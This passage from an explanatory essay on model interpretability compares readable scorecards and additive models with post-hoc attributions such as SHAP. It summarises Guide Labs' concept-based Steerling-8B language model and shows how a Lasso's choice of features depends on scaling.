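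The first part of the argument is easy to confirm with models A, B and C. Anyone who reads them can see which input each one uses, what rule it applies and what steps it takes to apply it, while no attribution gives all three pieces of information.

A readable model can also be more flexible than these. In an additive model, each feature has its own curve showing how many points each value earns, and the score is the sum of those points. Model D, whose score falls as income rises to 40 and then climbs steeply, is additive. SHAP gave the refused applicant's income −40 under both A and D, but anyone who saw D's curve would notice the dip. A developer might well decide the dip was a mistake and correct it before the lender refused anyone.

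The claim about accuracy is harder to assess. Logistic regression, one of the simplest readable models, was slightly less accurate than XGBoost across the 24 public datasets, and no linear model was accurate enough to qualify for Spieker and colleagues' tests on house prices and wine. These results count against plain linear models, and less clearly against additive ones, which can fit curves. But additive models can't represent a product such as *x*₁ × *x*₂, where the effect of one feature depends on the other, unless the developer adds a term for that pair. A lender would have to measure the loss of accuracy on its own applicants, and then decide whether being able to explain every decision correctly justifies a few more wrong ones.

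Larger models are also harder to understand by inspection. A person can follow a scorecard with eight features but would struggle to follow one with 800, even though nothing in it is hidden.

### A language model that adds up concepts

Language models are far too complex to write as a scorecard, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes an attempt to give one a scorecard as its last step. The company Guide Labs built the model, Steerling-8B, to meet five conditions for an explanation tied to the prediction:

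- *Nativeness*: the parts that the explanation names help to produce the output.
- *Agreement*: the explanation predicts how much the output will change if somebody alters one of those parts.
- *Validity*: the alterations are of a kind that the model met in training.
- *Interpretation*: the label on each part accurately describes what the part encodes.
- *Coverage*: the named parts account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder.

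Just before Steerling chooses a word, it splits its internal state into a sum of concepts. Over 33,000 of these have labels that Guide Labs fixed before training, such as topics and styles of writing. About three times as many have no label and emerge during training. The score of each possible next word is then

labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder.

The sum is exact, so an analyst can see how much each concept added and subtract that amount. For the validity condition, Guide Labs trained the model on text with random words masked. Masking a word to see its effect therefore gives the model input that resembles its training data, which avoids the objection that SHAP's invented applicants were unfamiliar inputs.

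The concepts account for 88% of the output by the paper's measure, or 89% after the model learned to follow instructions. These figures include the unlabelled concepts, so they don't measure how much of an output a person could explain in words. Another language model rated how well the labels matched the words their concepts make more likely, with an average score of about 3.8 out of 5.

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, with Steerling about 10% below their average and nearly 16 points behind the best. After instruction training, it scored 33.6% on a different set of tests, while the best of five competitors scored 55.4%. The competitors used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so readability alone can't explain the gap. The paper also makes a fairer comparison, between smaller models trained with and without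 the concept step, and reports that adding the step reduced performance only slightly and that the loss did not grow with scale.

Guide Labs doesn't claim that the whole model is understandable. The concept scores are exact, but the network that decides which concepts apply is as opaque as any other. A lender's model would have the same limitation if it calculated "financial stability" with a neural network and then gave 3 points for each unit of it. The concept's label could also be incomplete, a problem known as concept leakage. If "financial stability" also encoded the applicant's age, the points would be correct but the stated reason would mislead her.

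The paper defines a word's attribution as the change in the model's output when that word is masked, but the software computes Integrated Gradients, which can give a different value. For the product model at (3, 2), setting *x*₁ to zero lowers the output by 6, while Integrated Gradients attributes only 3 to *x*₁. The agreement condition therefore holds exactly for the concepts but not necessarily for the words.

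### Why the scorecard uses income

The paper objects to post-hoc methods on the grounds that a faithful explanation may describe an arbitrary choice among equally good models. Guide Labs responds by fixing, before training, the list of labelled concepts, the meaning of "absent" and the way contributions are added up, so that these are the same for every model the procedure can produce. This makes explanations of different models easier to compare, but the paper acknowledges that each training run still gives different parameters. Two runs could give the same concept very different weights.

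The same is true of the most transparent model a lender could use. Each row of this table is a complete scorecard for the flat-tax country:

| Points per thousand of income | Points per thousand of tax | The refused applicant's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 60 |
| 0 | 5 | 60 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 60 |
| 4 | −5 | 60 |

The first two are models A and B. Anyone can read all four, and they all give the same score to any given real applicant. The last takes points away for paying tax, but this doesn't change anyone's result. The refused applicant could study her lender's scorecard line by line and still not learn why it scores income instead of tax.

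The answer depends on how the lender trained the model, and it may be trivial. The Lasso, for example, selects the scorecard whose weights have the smallest total size. With both amounts in thousands, the totals are 2, 5, 3.5 and 9, so the Lasso keeps income. If the lender records tax in hundreds, the weights on tax shrink to a tenth, the totals become 2, 0.5, 1.25 and 4.5, and the Lasso keeps tax. Careful developers put all features on a common scale first, but income and tax then tie exactly, and the choice can depend on which column comes first in the file.
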